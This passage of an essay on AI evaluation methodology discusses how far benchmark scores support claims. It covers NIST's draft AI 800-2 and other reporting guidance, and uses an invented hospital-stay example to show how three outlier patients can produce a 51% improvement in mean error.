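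Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude more narrowly that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups. The low scores are trustworthy but the ranking of models is not, which is almost the reverse of the ImageNet result. When researchers resampled the test data, the top model for predicting grades changed more than half the time.

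### From a good forecast to a decision

A claim about use requires a judgement about what to do with a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this with WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark. Energy companies use forecasts of wind and sunlight to decide how much backup power to arrange. A rule such as "use the model with the lowest average error" is justified only if it reflects the real costs and benefits, treats different groups fairly and does not harm the wider system.

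An invented example shows how the rule could fail in each of these ways. Model A has the lowest average error in wind speed but fails to predict the two calm evenings a year when the grid runs short. Model B is slightly worse on ordinary days but predicts both evenings, so it is the better choice if a blackout costs far more than some wasted fuel. Model A might also be accurate near cities but inaccurate in rural areas with few weather stations. If every company switched to Model A, they would all run short on the same evening.

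### What NIST asks evaluators to report

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidelines for automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the main audience as technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. The comment period closed on March 31, and in early December NIST's list of updates still included no final version.

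The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* goes through the draft practice by practice. On reporting, NIST asks evaluators to:

- quantify the uncertainty from the choice of items and from variation between runs, and remember that factors such as prompt format may add more;
- consider publishing the result on each item alongside the overall score;
- release transcripts of what the models did, which NIST calls an emerging practice;
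- qualify their claims.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, because a mean and its standard error can hide both. They also want evaluators to state whether a person will check the model's work, because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough as an assistant but not to work alone.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on NIST's draft. The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they exclude, since the definition limits the claims they can make. But the document does not cover the interpretation of results, where most overclaiming happens.

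*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), sets a minimum for reports: the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also warns that a model that answers 87 of 100 questions correctly may be no better than one that answers 83, because the confidence intervals of their scores overlap, though a paired comparison could still show a clear difference.

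These documents contain little on measuring the effects of AI in use. A separate NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a structured way to assess real-world impact.

### Auditing a 51% improvement

In an invented example, researchers compare two models that predict how many days hospital patients will stay. They test both on 120 patients from one hospital's database and report that the new model's mean error is 51% lower.

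| | Old model's error (days) | New model's error (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 117 patients | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 patients | 79 | 15 |
| Mean of all 120 | 2.95 | 1.45 |
| Median of all 120 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The 51% figure is correct, but the new model is 10% worse for 97.5% of the patients. Its total error is 11.7 days higher than the old model's across those 117 patients and 192 days lower across the other three.

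The auditor should first read the three records. Perhaps the hospital never entered a discharge date, and the software counted the days until someone exported the data. If all three stays are errors of this kind, the new model is worse. If only two are, it still leads, 1.22 days to 1.66, but the lead depends on one patient. If all three patients really did stay for about three months, the improvement is real and could be very useful to someone who plans the hospital's beds.

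Its size depends on how common such patients are. Let p be their share of all patients, and suppose the errors stay the same:

old model's mean error = 1 + 78p

new model's mean error = 1.1 + 13.9p

| Share of very long stays | Old model | New model | Change in mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 10% higher |
| 0.1% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 3% higher |
| 1% | 1.78 | 1.24 | 30% lower |
| 2.5% (this benchmark) | 2.95 | 1.45 | 51% lower |

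The models have the same mean error when p is 0.1/64.1, or about one patient in 640. Three patients out of 120 give a Wilson interval for p from 0.9% to 7.1%. If the 120 are a random sample of the hospital's patients, the new model probably has the lower mean error there, but the reduction could be anywhere from 27% to 68%. That range is too narrow, because it assumes that every long-stay patient has the same errors as these three. The ordinary normal interval for the reduction in mean error runs from −0.3 to 3.3 days, so a reader relying on it couldn't rule out that the old model was better.

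The researchers may write:

> On 120 patients from one hospital's database, the new model's mean error was 1.45 days, compared with 2.95 for the old model (51% lower). The whole improvement came from three patients with very long stays. For the other 117, the mean error rose from 1.0 to 1.1 days.

They may not write:

> The new model predicts hospital stays twice as accurately.

Most readers would take the second version to mean that predictions improved for a typical patient, at any hospital. Broader claims than the first version need further data:

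| Claim | Further data |
|---|---|
| The new model has a lower mean error for this hospital's patients | A new random sample with extra long-stay patients, reweighted to the hospital's real mix |
| It is better at predicting hospital stays | The same test at other hospitals, with separate results for ordinary and very long stays |
| It helps hospitals to manage their beds | A trial in which some hospitals plan with the new model and others with the old one, comparing cancelled operations and empty beds |

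When 2.5% of patients have very long stays, a simple random sample would need about 4,000 patients to include 100 such stays, so the new sample should draw extra patients from this group.

### What the checks cost

One objection is that demands like these slow down useful evaluation. New models arrive every few months, and a hospital trial might finish after the model it tested is no longer in use. Ghosh (2026) acknowledges in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that defining good tasks, scoring them reliably and checking that the results support the claims takes real work. A developer choosing between two prototypes may be better off with a rough test today than a careful one next year.

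This argument is a good reason not to require a field trial for every score, but it doesn't justify skipping the checks that exposed the problem in the hospital example. The researchers could calculate the median, the split between 3 patients and 117, and the break-even share in minutes from a file they already had. Reading three records might take an afternoon. More demanding tests are necessary only for broader claims, so a team in a hurry can publish the narrow claim the same day.

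If every item is published, the questions can end up in training data, so ISED recommends holding some of them back. Builders can still publish each model's score on each numbered item without publishing its text, which is enough for others to compare models and look for influential items. ISED also suggests matching disclosure to a system's potential impact and risks, and warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming.

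Salaudeen and colleagues caution that no checklist can settle whether a claim is valid. The one below is a minimum and overlaps with the recommendations of Bean and colleagues, who also ask for representative data, statistical comparisons and an analysis of errors.

| What to report | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| The claim in one sentence, with the target population and what it excludes | Almost none |
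| The source pool, every selection rule, and any models that helped choose the items | Almost none for the builder, hours or days for an outsider |
| The model version, settings, number of runs, scoring rule and conflicts of interest | Almost none |
| An interval that allows for clusters, labelled as covering these items or similar ones | Minutes |
| The mean, the median, a tail measure, and the share of all error from the worst 1% and 5% of items | Minutes |
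| The smallest number of removed items found to reverse the result | Minutes for a plain mean |
| What reviewers found when they read those items, and the scores before and after any corrections | Hours to days |
| Each model's score on each item, with the text withheld if necessary | Almost none |
| Results on new items and other sources, if the claim extends to them | Days to months |
| Outcomes under working conditions, if the claim is about use | Often months |
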